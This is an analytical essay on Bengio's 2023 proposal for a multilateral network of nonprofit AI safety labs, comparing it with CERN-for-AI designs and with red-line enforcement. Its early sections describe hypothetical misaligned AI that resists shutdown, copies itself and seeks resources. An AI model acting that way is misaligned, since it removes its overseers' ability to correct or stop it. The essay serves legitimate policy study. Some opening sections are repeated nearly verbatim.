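# Yoshua Bengio's proposal for an international network of nonprofit AI safety labs

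## What Bengio proposed in 2023

In 2023, Yoshua Bengio proposed that a group of democratic countries fund and jointly oversee a network of several independent nonprofit AI safety labs. The labs would look for ways to protect people against AI systems that escape human control or are used by people with harmful aims. Bengio is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and founded Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, the technique behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

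Bengio set out the plan in four texts in 2023. *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* described the labs to a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July. *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio* is a short version he wrote for a 3 August meeting, addressed to a working group of the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the US president. *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, published in the *Journal of Democracy* in September, gives the full argument. *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* went to a Senate forum on AI risk on 6 December. The core of the plan is the same in all four, but they differ on points that anybody building the network would have to settle, such as who may join and how powerful the labs' own AI systems should be.

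Bengio's proposal grew out of a change in his view of how soon AI would reach roughly human ability. He had expected it to take between a few decades and a century, but after the jump in ability that came with ChatGPT, he revised this to between a few years and a couple of decades. The short end of that range worried him most, because governments and international bodies would probably need more than five years to prepare. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a temporary halt to the development of more powerful systems. Two months later he signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. LeCun publicly disagreed with both. Bengio took the disagreement among experts as a sign of uncertainty and a reason to study the risks harder. In 2025 he founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to which Canada and Germany awarded CAN$300 million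 in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*.

### Misalignment, rogue AI and defensive AI

Bengio starts from a problem that economists know from contract theory. Party A relies on party B to get something done, but A can't specify in advance what B should do in every circumstance. A competent B can therefore follow the wording of the contract and still defeat its purpose. When A is a person and B is an AI system, the gap between what the person wants and what the system pursues is called *misalignment*. A chatbot that insults its user is a minor example. The gap becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable, because people tend to close a loophole only after it has been exploited, and the first time a superhuman system exploits one, the damage may be irreversible. *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* defines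 a superhuman AI as one that outperforms people on a vast array of tasks.

Staying switched on and gaining power are useful for almost any goal, so even a slightly misaligned AI system could pursue both without anyone asking it to. It would then resist when its operators tried to shut it down. It might copy itself onto other computers, as a computer virus does, and look for the electricity and other resources it needs to keep running.

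In the September essay, Bengio sorts harms from AI by whether people intend them and by who is at odds with whom. Criminals may use AI as a weapon, for fraud, cyberattacks or launching a bioweapon, which puts the operator at odds with society. An operator may also cause harm unintentionally, for example with a system that discriminates against women, which puts the AI at odds with the operator. Or the operator may lose control of the system, which puts the AI at odds with both the operator and society. *Rogue AI* is Bengio's term for a powerful AI system that tries to carry out harmful goals, whether or not a person intended them. The term covers AI that criminals use as a weapon and AI that escapes its operator's control, but not a system that discriminates by accident.

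Bengio first used the term "rogue AI" more narrowly. In July he still wrote of "rogue AIs or AI-equipped bad actors", as if these were separate dangers. From August on, he also counted a terrorist's AI as a rogue AI. The broader definition widens the labs' job, which Bengio saw would require more than AI researchers. In the transcript of the July hearing, the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he asks for specialists in national security, bioweapons and chemical weapons to work alongside them.

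*Countermeasures* are research and tools meant to detect, resist or contain rogue AI. Many could be ordinary cybersecurity measures. The most ambitious is *defensive AI*, an AI system built to protect people from harmful AI systems.

### The argument for a Plan B

Bengio's other two recommendations were to regulate AI and to pay for much more open research on making it safe. Why add secret labs to that? In a blog post that introduced the essay, Bengio, in *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, put the question as one about insurance: if the rules turn out to have holes, and the stakes are this high, shouldn't there be a plan B? The reasoning in the essay goes roughly like this:

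1. Regulation will lower the chance that a rogue AI appears, but not to zero.
2. A rogue AI could cause a catastrophe so large that even a very small chance of it is unacceptable.
3. So people need a defence that still works after regulation has failed.
4. A rogue AI may be smarter than the people it threatens, and people alone could not hold it off.
5. So the defence will need AI systems that are also smarter than people, and those systems have to be safe.

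The claim about regulation is the best supported of these. Bengio lists several ways rules can fail. Some countries will have weak rules or none. Competing companies and armies may skimp on safety, terrorists and criminal gangs will ignore the rules, and other people will break them through carelessness. Lawmakers may also act too late or get the rules wrong, since nobody yet knows the best way to measure the dangers. Even so, he said at the hearing that, by his calculations, the right rules could cut the probability of a rogue AI "by maybe a factor of 100". He did not show the calculation, so the number is best read as a statement of how much he expected from regulation.

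Bengio's premise that even the tiniest chance of catastrophe is unacceptable is too strong if taken literally. It would rule out the labs he proposed, because they would work with powerful AI systems and add some small chance of disaster. Bengio acknowledged this danger when he told the senators that the work had to proceed carefully, "so that we don't create the problem that we're trying to solve".

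The argument is easier to defend as a comparison of two risks. Let *p* be the chance that a rogue AI appears despite regulation, *d* the share of those cases in which countermeasures prevent a catastrophe, and *q* the chance that the labs' own work causes one. As long as the probabilities are small, the network makes people safer if *p* × *d* is greater than *q*. If *p* is one in a thousand and countermeasures work half the time, *q* has to stay below one in two thousand. Bengio gave no estimate of *d* or *q*, and it is hard to see how anyone could have in 2023. Better regulation would lower *p*, and so the labs would have to keep *q* lower too for the network to make people safer.

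Bengio gives several scenarios to support his claim that people will need help from machines. Armies of AI "trolls" could study the online history of each person they want to influence, start conversations and shift that person's political views. Millions of computer viruses could launch a coordinated attack that no human team could devise and that would defeat defences designed for human attackers. AI systems might help to build biological weapons, or later build them on their own. He writes that it "seems logical" to use help that is smarter than humans against an enemy that is also smarter than humans.

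That inference is plausible, but I think it's weaker than the rest because a defender doesn't always have to match the attacker's intelligence.

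## What Bengio proposed in 2023

Yoshua Bengio proposed that a group of democratic countries fund and jointly oversee a network of independent nonprofit AI safety labs. The labs would research ways to protect people from AI systems that escape human control or are used by people with harmful aims. Bengio is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and the founder of Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, the technique behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

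Bengio set out the plan in four texts. He described the labs to a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023). *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio* (2023) is a short version, written for a meeting on 3 August and addressed to a working group of the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the US president. *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), published in the *Journal of Democracy* in September, contains the full argument. *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) went to a Senate forum on AI risk on 6 December. The core of the plan is the same in all four texts, but they differ on points that anybody building the network would have to settle, such as who may join and how powerful the labs' own AI systems should be.

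Bengio made the proposal because he had changed his mind about how soon AI might reach roughly human ability. He had thought it was between a few decades and a century away, but systems like ChatGPT led him to revise this to between a few years and a couple of decades. The shorter estimates worried him most, because governments and international bodies would probably need more than five years to prepare. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a temporary halt to developing more powerful systems. Two months later he signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. LeCun publicly disagreed with both. Bengio saw the disagreement among experts as a sign of uncertainty and a reason to study the risks more intensively. In 2025 he founded his own nonprofit, LawZero, to which Canada and Germany awarded CAN$300 million in September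 2026, according to The Straits Times' *'Godfather of AI' says humanity is 'losing control' of the technology*.

### Misalignment, rogue AI and defensive AI

Bengio starts from a problem in contract theory. Party A relies on party B to do something but can't specify in advance what B should do in every circumstance, so a competent B can follow the letter of the contract and still defeat its purpose. When A is a person and B is an AI system, the gap between what the person wants and what the system pursues is called *misalignment*. A chatbot that insults its user is a minor example. The gap becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable, because people tend to close a loophole only after it has been exploited, and a superhuman system may do irreversible damage the first time. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio defines a superhuman AI as one that outperforms people on a vast array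 of tasks.

Even a slight misalignment might be enough to make an AI system dangerous. Staying switched on and gaining power are useful for almost any goal, so a system could come to pursue both without being asked to. It would then resist its operators' attempts to shut it down. It might copy itself onto other computers, as a virus does, and look for the electricity and other resources it needs to keep running.

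In the September essay, Bengio sorts the harms from AI by whether people intend them and by who is at odds with whom. Criminals may use AI to commit fraud, carry out cyberattacks or launch a bioweapon, which puts the operator at odds with society. An operator may also do harm unintentionally, for example with a system that discriminates against women, and then the AI is at odds with the operator. Or the operator may lose control of the system, which puts the AI at odds with both the operator and society. Bengio uses the term *rogue AI* for a powerful AI system that tries to carry out harmful goals, whether or not a person intended them. The term covers AI that criminals use as a weapon and systems that escape their operator's control, but not a system that discriminates by accident.

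In July 2023 Bengio still wrote of "rogue AIs or AI-equipped bad actors", as if these were separate dangers. From August on, he counted a terrorist's AI as a rogue AI too. The broader definition gives the labs a broader job, and Bengio saw that AI researchers could not do it alone. In the transcript of the July hearing, the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he asks for specialists in national security, bioweapons and chemical weapons to work alongside them.

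*Countermeasures* are research and tools meant to detect, resist or contain rogue AI. Many could be ordinary cybersecurity measures. The most ambitious is *defensive AI*, an AI system built to protect people against harmful ones.

### The argument for a Plan B

Bengio also wanted governments to regulate AI and to pay for much more open research on making it safe. Why add secretive labs to that? In a blog post that introduced the essay, Bengio, in *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, put it as a question about insurance: if the rules turn out to have holes, and the stakes are this high, shouldn't there be a plan B? The reasoning in the essay goes roughly like this:

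1. Regulation will lower the chance that a rogue AI appears, but not to zero.
2. A rogue AI could cause a catastrophe so large that even a very small chance of it is unacceptable.
3. So people need a defence that still works after regulation has failed.
4. A rogue AI may be smarter than the people it threatens, and people alone could not hold it off.
5. So the defence will need AI systems that are also smarter than people, and those systems have to be safe.

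The claim about regulation has the most support. Bengio lists several ways rules can fail. Some countries will have weak rules or none. Competing companies and armies may skimp on safety, terrorists and criminal gangs will ignore the rules, and other people will break them through carelessness. Lawmakers may also act too late or get the rules wrong, since nobody yet knows the best way to measure the dangers. Bengio still expected a great deal from regulation, and said at the hearing that, by his calculations, the right rules could cut the probability of a rogue AI "by maybe a factor of 100". He did not show the calculation, so the number is best read as a rough statement of confidence.

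Bengio's premise that even the tiniest chance of catastrophe is unacceptable is too strong if taken literally. It would rule out his own labs, which would add some small chance of disaster by working with powerful AI systems. Bengio was aware of this danger, and told the senators that the work had to proceed carefully, "so that we don't create the problem that we're trying to solve".

A more defensible version of the argument compares the risk the labs would remove with the risk they would add. Let *p* be the chance that a rogue AI appears despite regulation, *d* the share of those cases in which the countermeasures prevent a catastrophe, and *q* the chance that the labs' own work causes one. As long as the probabilities are small, the network makes people safer if *p* × *d* is greater than *q*. If *p* is one in a thousand and the countermeasures work half the time, *q* has to be below one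 in two thousand. Bengio gave no estimate of *d* or *q*, and it is hard to see how anyone could have done so in 2023. Better regulation would lower *p*, and *q* would then have to be lower too for the network to make people safer.

Bengio supports his claim that people will need help from machines with some scenarios. Armies of AI "trolls" could study the online history of each person they want to influence, start conversations and shift that person's political views. Millions of computer viruses could attack in a coordinated way that no human team could devise. AI systems might help to build biological weapons, or later build them on their own. He writes that it "seems logical" to use smarter-than-human assistance against an enemy that is smarter than humans.

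This is plausible, but it doesn't hold for every threat, because a defender doesn't always have to match the attacker's intelligence. Computers today run almost any code loaded onto them, with virus checks added on top. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who testified beside Bengio in July, wanted computers to run only programs that come with proof that they are safe. Attackers could then get around the check only by developing their own hardware, which he thought would cost them tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Bengio himself proposed countering the trolls without advanced AI, by tying every social media account to a human being who has registered in person. A lab with this mission could therefore do plenty of work without building a superhuman defender.

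Nobody knows how to build a superhuman defensive AI that is guaranteed to be safe, even where one is necessary. An operator might seize it, or its operators might lose control of it, and in either case it would become a rogue AI. This is why Bengio insists on the institutional design, most of which is meant to prevent any one person, company or state from turning the labs' work against everyone else.

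### From the July testimony to the September essay

In his July testimony, Bengio made three recommendations. The first was national and international regulation, and the second was a large increase in open research on AI safety and governance. The third was research on countermeasures, "shared as well as classified", in secure, decentralized labs under multilateral oversight. He preferred a network to one central institute because labs with independent research directions would probably be more efficient, and spreading them across several countries would make the effort more robust. The labs should "ideally" be nonprofit and nongovernmental, and auditors could check them against rules set by the international community and the participating governments. He did not restrict membership to democracies. Near the end of the testimony, he called for a worldwide treaty covering countermeasures,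 safety and governance.

His spoken remarks that afternoon were narrower. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, wanted a new US body to research countermeasures as well as set rules. Bengio replied that the organizations doing this research shouldn't be for-profit, and that the United States shouldn't do it alone, since a democracy with power over a superhuman AI might one day stop being a democracy. The labs would sit under a common multilateral umbrella. He suggested that this might start with the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) or the G7 group of rich democracies, which between them had most of the expertise. On safety rules he wanted agreement with China first, and a role for the United Nations, but he wanted to keep the work on countermeasures among allies. This is compatible with the treaty if the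 treaty sets common standards, for cybersecurity for example, while the research stays among allies, but Bengio did not spell that out.

The August statement is the most security-minded of the four texts. Bengio now made two recommendations instead of three, and the second combined "classified research on countermeasures" with open safety research in universities. The network's members would be like-minded countries, "maybe Five Eyes". Their labs would run much like academic labs, but they would share results only within the network and have enough money for talent and expensive computing equipment. They would also work closely with the members' national-security agencies, which could help them understand the threats and would have to put the defences in place. Even so, he said the immediate and primary step was to talk with China about common standards for managing AI risk.

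In September Bengio returned to three recommendations and described the network in full. Its main features are these:

- Several labs, in several democracies, pursue their own lines of research and share their progress with one another.
- Each lab is a nonprofit, independent of any government.
- Governments pay most of the cost, and they negotiate the funding together.
- The labs have one mission, the safe defence of humanity against rogue AI.
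- The rules forbid them to use AI for military or economic dominance.
- Defensive methods, and any advances in AI capabilities that come out of the work, stay confidential within the network.
- An umbrella organization coordinates the labs, sets their governance and safety standards, and may pool computing power and part of the money.
- That organization works with a globally representative body and has a link to an institution such as the United Nations.

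Much of Bengio's proposal follows from a worry about conflicts of interest. Investors in a for-profit lab would expect growing revenue and market share, which would give the lab a reason to keep its discoveries from other labs and to cut corners on safety. His example is an AI that cannot act on its own, which is safer than one that can but has far fewer commercial uses. Governments might be tempted to use the labs' advances against other countries or against political opponents at home. Bengio therefore wants them to negotiate the funding jointly, so that no single funder can attach its own conditions.

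Bengio prefers several labs mostly because he fears a *single point of failure*, meaning one lab, company or state whose error, capture or collapse would leave everyone else undefended. If one lab produced a rogue AI, or one member country stopped being a democracy, the others could respond with AI of comparable power. This works only if the labs' AI stays roughly equal in power, and Bengio relies on the labs sharing results to keep it so.

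Bengio wanted the labs to keep their defensive methods secret so that attackers, whether human or AI, could not study them and work around them. Secrecy might also help the network stay ahead, since he assumed that whoever builds a rogue AI will probably draw on the latest published research. He thought safe and beneficial applications, in medicine or against climate change, should still be shared with universities and companies, and that some of the safety methods should probably be shared with every country, including nondemocratic ones.

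The labs would be publicly governed, with member countries jointly overseeing the work and public money paying for most of it. No state would own the labs, and no single government would direct them. Bengio's description therefore excludes national laboratories that report to a ministry and companies with government contracts. He nonetheless wanted the labs to collaborate closely with national-security agencies, because somebody has to deploy the defences. That collaboration conflicts with the labs' independence from governments. Bengio called for "an appropriate governance structure" to address this, but did not describe it further.

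The labs were also part of his plans for regulation. Licences and limits on open-source release would allow only a few organizations to work with the most dangerous systems, giving whoever ran those organizations a great deal of power. In July he had asked that a substantial fraction of the licence holders be required to spread the benefits, through public funding or global public-good objectives. In the September essay he treats the labs' mission and governance as a safeguard against the same concentration of power.

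### "Frontier AI labs" in December

In October, the proposal got a catchier name when the science writer Susan D'Agostino interviewed Bengio for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The headline of the interview, *‘AI Godfather’ Yoshua Bengio* (2023), called for a "humanity defense organization", and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) listed it in its newsletter of 19 October. The singular is a little misleading, because Bengio had argued in July against a centralized research centre. He also discusses regulation in the interview, saying in a passage quoted in The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio fears catastrophic AI risks, calls for 'defense of humanity' organization* that lowering the probability of a catastrophe is equivalent to pushing back its date. On that view, regulation gives people more time, and the labs are one way to use it.

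The December statement contains the largest change. Bengio now asked for "multiple government-funded non-profit Frontier AI labs" spread over several liberal democracies. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so the name puts the labs in the same class as the leading companies. He wrote that the labs should share information so that if "one of the AGIs" becomes rogue, the others can help defend democracy and humanity. This implies that the labs would have artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as generalist, autonomous systems that match or surpass people in most or all knowledge work.

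The December proposal was less of a change than it seems, because Bengio had already written in September that a rogue AI should face several good AIs "of at least equal capability". A defender can meet that standard only by working at the frontier. In December he made that commitment explicit, which raised the likely budget from that of a group of security research institutes, as a planner might have assumed from the July testimony alone, to that of training some of the most powerful AI systems in the world. This commitment also brings the plan closest to some of the rival designs for a joint laboratory known as a "CERN for AI".

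Bengio also warned that without further progress on controlling AI, "we must not precipitate an AI race". His main recommendation in December was that developers of potentially catastrophic systems should have to demonstrate safety before full training, and he made no exception for publicly funded labs. Together, these statements imply that the labs may build their defenders only once they can show that the defenders are safe. Bengio did not say what the network should do if somebody else builds a dangerous system first.

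The main differences between the four texts are these:

| | July | August | September | December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place among the recommendations | Third of three | Half of the second of two | Third of three | Part of the second of two |
| Location of the labs | Several countries | Like-minded democracies, "maybe Five Eyes" | A group of democracies | Several liberal democracies |
| Legal form | "Ideally" nonprofit and nongovernmental | Nonprofit and independent | Nonprofit and nongovernmental | Nonprofit |
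| Funding | Government investment | Mostly governments | Mostly governments | Governments |
| Results | "Shared as well as classified" | Classified, shared only in the network | Confidential, with exceptions | Shared among the labs |
| What the labs work on | Countermeasures | AI and national-security methods | Safe defensive AI and other countermeasures | Alignment and countermeasures, with frontier AI |
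| Oversight | Multilateral, with possible audits | Multilateral coordination | Umbrella organization with a global link | A board with, for example, civil society, independent academics and other countries |

### What Bengio left open

None of the texts contains a budget. In July Bengio compared the investment he wanted to that in the space programme and nuclear technology, and at the hearing he asked for at least as much money for protection as the world was spending on making AI more capable. Russell estimated that AGI start-ups were receiving roughly $10 billion a month, which would make Bengio's target about $120 billion a year. But that sum was for regulation, safety research and countermeasures together, and Bengio never said what share the labs should get. Russell concluded from the same figure that no government agency would be able to match the companies' spending.

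Bengio did not specify how many labs the network should have, writing only "several" or "multiple". It would need at least three for a rogue AI from one lab to face several good AIs from other labs, and he gave no upper limit. He wanted governments to begin at once, "preferably in the coming months", but he did not say when the first lab should open or set deadlines for its work.

The gaps in the decision-making rules are more serious. Bengio named groups that might sit on a board but did not say how many seats each would have or whether one member could veto a decision. One of his reasons for the network was that a member country might stop being a democracy, but he described no procedure for suspending that country or cutting off its lab's access to shared results. He also did not say who would decide whether an AI system had gone rogue or who could deploy a defensive AI against it.

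## Choosing the mission: safety research, defences or frontier models

Founders need to decide what the labs will produce before they can settle the budget, the secrecy rules and most of the other points Bengio left open. The labs could do safety research and publish it, develop countermeasures for the people who would have to use them, or build frontier models under public control. One institution could take on all three missions, but each needs different partners and a different amount of compute.

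### What each mission requires

A lab for safety research would produce tests that show whether a model can do something dangerous, training methods that make models more reliable, and procedures for running models safely. AI developers would be its main users, along with regulators who need tests to write into their rules. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which Bengio co-wrote, described such a lab in the same month as his Senate testimony. The paper's "AI Safety Project" would resemble CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. It would have a lot of compute, good engineers and agreements with AI companies about access to their models.

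Those agreements may be hard to get. Companies have good reasons to refuse, since outside researchers could copy a model's weights, imitate the model by collecting its answers, or work out how to rebuild it. Ho and colleagues point out that some research needs less access. Researchers can develop tests, or try to provoke a model into misbehaving, through the same online access that paying customers have. Studying what happens inside a model requires its weights, but an older, less sensitive model may be enough. A safety lab could therefore start with customer access and an older model's weights, though it might miss dangers that first appear in the newest models.

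Even research of this kind can need expensive computers. Pierre Baldi, who wants a CERN-sized computing facility for academic AI research, considered plans in which groups of universities share centres costing $10 million to $100 million. He thought at least 100 times as much was needed, which implies $1 billion to $10 billion or more. His estimate was for AI research in general, and a lab that only tests other people's models could manage with less.

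A countermeasures lab would produce defences against attacks, such as patches for vulnerable software, tools that detect intruders, or a defensive AI. Its users would be cybersecurity agencies, health authorities and the companies that run power grids. It would need access to the systems it protects and to what security agencies know about attackers. The compute it needs is the hardest to estimate. A program that checks software for known kinds of flaws may run on ordinary computers, while a defensive AI meant to match a rogue AI takes as much compute as the rogue AI did, and perhaps more.

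A frontier lab's product is the model. The lab doesn't have to ask anyone else for access to one, but it has to keep up with the leading companies in compute, data and staff. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, wanted €35 billion over three years for a European frontier lab. Researchers, governments and businesses could use the model, depending on how much access the founders allow.

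A frontier lab can also do safety research on its own models, and Ho and colleagues expect it would. A safety lab without a frontier model depends on companies that may withdraw their cooperation. This gives it an ongoing reason to ask for money to train its own model, even if its founders never planned to. The founding agreement should therefore state whether the labs may train models, and up to what level of capability.

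### What the labs would do about an attack on hospitals

Suppose criminals use an AI system to find an unknown flaw in the software that many hospitals use for patient records. The system writes a program that exploits the flaw, and by the next morning forty hospitals can't open their records.

Long before the attack, a safety lab would have measured how well AI models find such flaws and published the test. Developers could then have trained their models to refuse such requests, or watched for customers who were probing medical software. These measures help if the criminals rent their AI from a careful company, but not if they have downloaded a model whose weights are public and removed its safeguards.

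A countermeasures lab would try to find the flaw before the criminals do. It could search the software with its own AI, warn the manufacturer and help write the patch. It could also build a copy of a hospital network, let an AI attack it and learn the early signs of an intrusion. This would protect the hospitals no matter where the criminals got their AI. But the hospitals would still have to install the patch, and one that can't easily take its records offline may put that off for weeks.

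Software repairs are also hard to reconcile with Bengio's wish to keep defensive methods confidential. The lab can keep the AI that finds flaws secret, but once thousands of hospitals have the repaired software, attackers can compare it with the old version and see where the flaw was.

A frontier lab could give the manufacturer a powerful model to check its software. Ho and colleagues list repairs to critical infrastructure among the uses of a publicly controlled frontier model. But nobody at the lab would be responsible for checking hospital software unless the lab's mandate included defence. The model would also be dangerous if criminals gained access to it, because it could find the same flaws for them.

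### Where Bengio's labs fit

Bengio's plan combines countermeasures with part of the frontier mission. Countermeasures appear in all four of his 2023 texts. The plan includes frontier work because its defenders have to match a rogue AI in capability, but it leaves out public access to the labs' most capable models.

Bengio left most safety research to universities. The labs would still have to do some of it to keep their own defensive AI under control.

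Founders could also have the labs develop countermeasures without training frontier models, at least at first. The labs would use companies' models, or models with public weights, to find flaws and to play the attacker in exercises. This would be cheaper and let them start much sooner. But a company might cut off access, or its own model might be the one that goes rogue. If the network can't get reliable access to good enough models, or if tests show that weaker defenders fail, the founders would have a much stronger case for paying for frontier training than they have now. Bengio's reasoning supports having capable defenders available, but it doesn't show that the labs must begin by building them.

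### What people mean by a "CERN for AI"

A founder looking for allies will soon meet supporters of a "CERN for AI", who often want different things. The Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use the label. Some would create a public counterweight to the AI companies, and some an international testing institute. Others would give Europe enough computing power to compete, or set up a joint project to build frontier models.

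The testing institute has a safety research mission, and the joint project has a frontier mission. A public counterweight could have either, and a plan for more computing power needn't have a research mission. None of the four is mainly about defence against rogue AI, so a minister who supports a CERN for AI hasn't thereby agreed to anything like Bengio's network. Darryl Wright, in a project for an October 2023 course on AI governance, complained that it was unclear whether such proposals were meant to promote safety or capabilities.

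The European Commission has used the label loosely as well. A spokeswoman told Swissinfo that the reference to CERN in an EU initiative was symbolic and gave no role to Switzerland, where CERN is based. Cairne, a European confederation of AI laboratories, complained in Science|Business that none of the Commission's initiatives contained a CERN for AI or followed the CERN model.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who says he first proposed a CERN for AI in 2017, supports a version for AI safety on the condition that it balances "the portfolio of risks", which suggests a broader agenda than rogue AI. His version is close to the AI Safety Project. Chatham House, the London policy institute, suggests in an article on the CERN model that such an institution could negotiate access to companies' models so that independent researchers can test and compare them. That would deal with the safety lab's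 biggest practical problem without the lab needing a frontier model of its own.

In the paper that describes the AI Safety Project, Ho and colleagues also describe a "Frontier AI Collaborative", a partnership of governments and companies that would develop frontier AI or buy access to it. It would mainly aim to bring the benefits of AI to societies that companies serve badly. They compare it to Gavi, which negotiates bulk purchases of vaccines for poorer countries. The partnership could also offer access to states as a reward for accepting AI regulation, and let experts study new threats before other people have equally capable systems. That last use is close to Bengio's idea of defence. However, a partnership for spreading AI may also spread dangerous AI, and Ho and colleagues weren't sure it could avoid this.

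Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, goes furthest towards frontier models. He wants companies and countries to pool their work in one civilian project that would eventually lead the world in AI capabilities. The order of the steps matters a great deal to him:

1. The members develop chips and data centres secure enough to prevent theft of the weights.
2. They work on safety together and agree on a plan for going beyond human-level AI.
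3. They build the more capable systems.
4. They distribute smaller versions of those systems around the world.

Brundage argues that a project with a large lead could take its time over safety, and that a small competitor couldn't catch up by being reckless. This depends on the biggest developers joining, or at least falling far behind. Otherwise the project is one more competitor and can't take its time. Brundage calls the idea far from ready for policymakers and isn't sure it's the right plan. He also leaves measures that make society more resilient to others, so his version wouldn't necessarily help the hospitals. MAGIC, a proposal for a single international facility, would remove the competitors by making advanced AI development illegal everywhere else.

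*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) is the Centre for Future Generations' blueprint for a European institution whose core mission is to solve the scientific problem of making AI trustworthy. The think tank also promises economic and security benefits. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, it says that an institute able to build world-leading models could win the EU a market share worth trillions of euros. On its *CERN for AI* page, it adds protection against cyberattacks, disinformation and terrorism.

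Promising a broad list of benefits makes it easier to win over finance ministers, but if researchers later want to delay a model because they don't understand it, the people who were promised market share will want it released. Although Bengio kept for-profit investors out of his labs to avoid this pressure, a government that expects an economic return can apply it too. A European institution could reduce the pressure by putting trustworthiness above revenue in its charter and letting someone with no commercial duties decide on releases.

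Sorted by mission, the designs look like this:

| Design | Safety research | Countermeasures | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio's network | Needed for safe defenders | Main mission | For defence |
| AI Safety Project | Main mission | Indirect | No |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Likely | Possible use | Main mission, with broad access |
| Brundage's project | Before scaling up | Largely outside the project | Main mission |
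| European blueprint | Core mission | Promised benefit | To be built in Europe |

### The case for enforcement first

Some campaigners think that all three missions are a distraction. In their view, researchers already know many measures that would make AI safer, but governments aren't willing to make companies adopt them. They want states to agree first on red lines, or limits that no AI developer may cross. They then want an inspection body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards and carries out inspections.

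There is some evidence that companies neglect measures they could already take. SaferAI, an organization that rates how AI companies manage risk, gave its best score, 35%, to Anthropic. A company that copied the best practices of every competitor would have scored 59%. The gap suggests that companies could improve a lot without new research, although a high score for risk management doesn't prove that a company's AI is safe.

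The campaigners expect a new public lab to trail the companies by two or three generations, unless the companies pause and join it. That may be more feasible than it sounds. According to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), an interviewer at Davos asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if all the other big companies were willing. He answered, "I think so", and said he had always dreamed of scientific collaboration near the arrival of AGI. But the question assumed that the other companies would agree, and nobody knows how to get them to do so.

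Countermeasures can also fail for lack of political will. Biosecurity specialists have long asked for laws that require DNA manufacturers to screen orders for dangerous sequences. The method exists and is fairly cheap, yet screening is still not a general legal requirement. Governments might also ignore similar defences that a new lab invented.

Red lines already have some support. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2026), director of the French AI safety organization CeSIA, started the Global Call for AI Red Lines, and his CV lists 12 Nobel laureates among its supporters. According to a post in *Charbel-Raphaël's Shortform*, France got the UN Security Council to discuss loss of control over AI as a matter of international peace and security, and called for rules like those for nuclear technology after 1945.

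Supporters of red lines also argue that treaties needn't wait until the science is settled. States strengthened the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals in stages, as experts reviewed the evidence. The EU passed its AI Act before anyone had worked out every technical threshold, and set up an office to work on the rest afterwards.

### Why inspectors would still need labs

Bengio would agree with much of this, since he also asked for regulation and wanted the labs as a backup. The disagreement is about what to do first, and whether the labs would take money or attention away from regulation.

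Inspectors also need something to measure. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium, but no instrument shows whether an AI system is misaligned. According to Brundage, sceptical outsiders must also be able to check a system's safety without making the system easier to steal. France's proposal depends on good tests too, because it includes independent evaluation of models. In the hospital example, a red line might forbid releasing any model that can break into hospital networks unaided. Somebody would have to develop a test for that and keep updating it as the software and the models change.

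States could cap the size of training runs without much new science and without knowing how to make a model safe. Inspectors can count chips and look for the large data centres that frontier training requires. States could start with such a cap while researchers develop better tests. But a rule that allows safe systems and stops dangerous ones, which Bengio asked for in December 2023, can't work until somebody can tell them apart.

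A cap also weakens over time. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If that continued, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $1 million in four years and $100,000 in six. Inspectors could watch a few dozen huge data centres, but not everyone with $100,000. The estimates are from 2022 and 2023, so the pace may have changed, but any steady fall has the same effect. The treaty would delay the spread of a dangerous capability, and people would still need defences by the time it spread.

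Another reason for doubt, according to Ho and colleagues, is that states may refuse inspections for fear of exposing secrets. Negotiations over checks on chemical weapons were difficult, and those for biological weapons failed. Frazier's *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation* takes the opposite position to the campaigners, putting joint research before international rules. The Future of Life Institute (2024), which campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, has proposed building both kinds of institution together. Under its plan, only countries that accept checks on their computing could import large numbers of chips, and the inspection agency would supervise the release of models from a shared laboratory.

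### Which premises decide the dispute

The choice of mission depends heavily on how capable an AI the founders are worried about. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, thinks about 40 fairly easy measures would deal with much of the danger from misaligned AI, but that companies lack the time or will to adopt them. The campaigners quote him in support, but they accept that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. If the main danger comes from systems like today's, enforcing known measures would probably help more than a new lab. But the rogue AI Bengio describes may be much smarter than people, and known measures may not be enough to control it.

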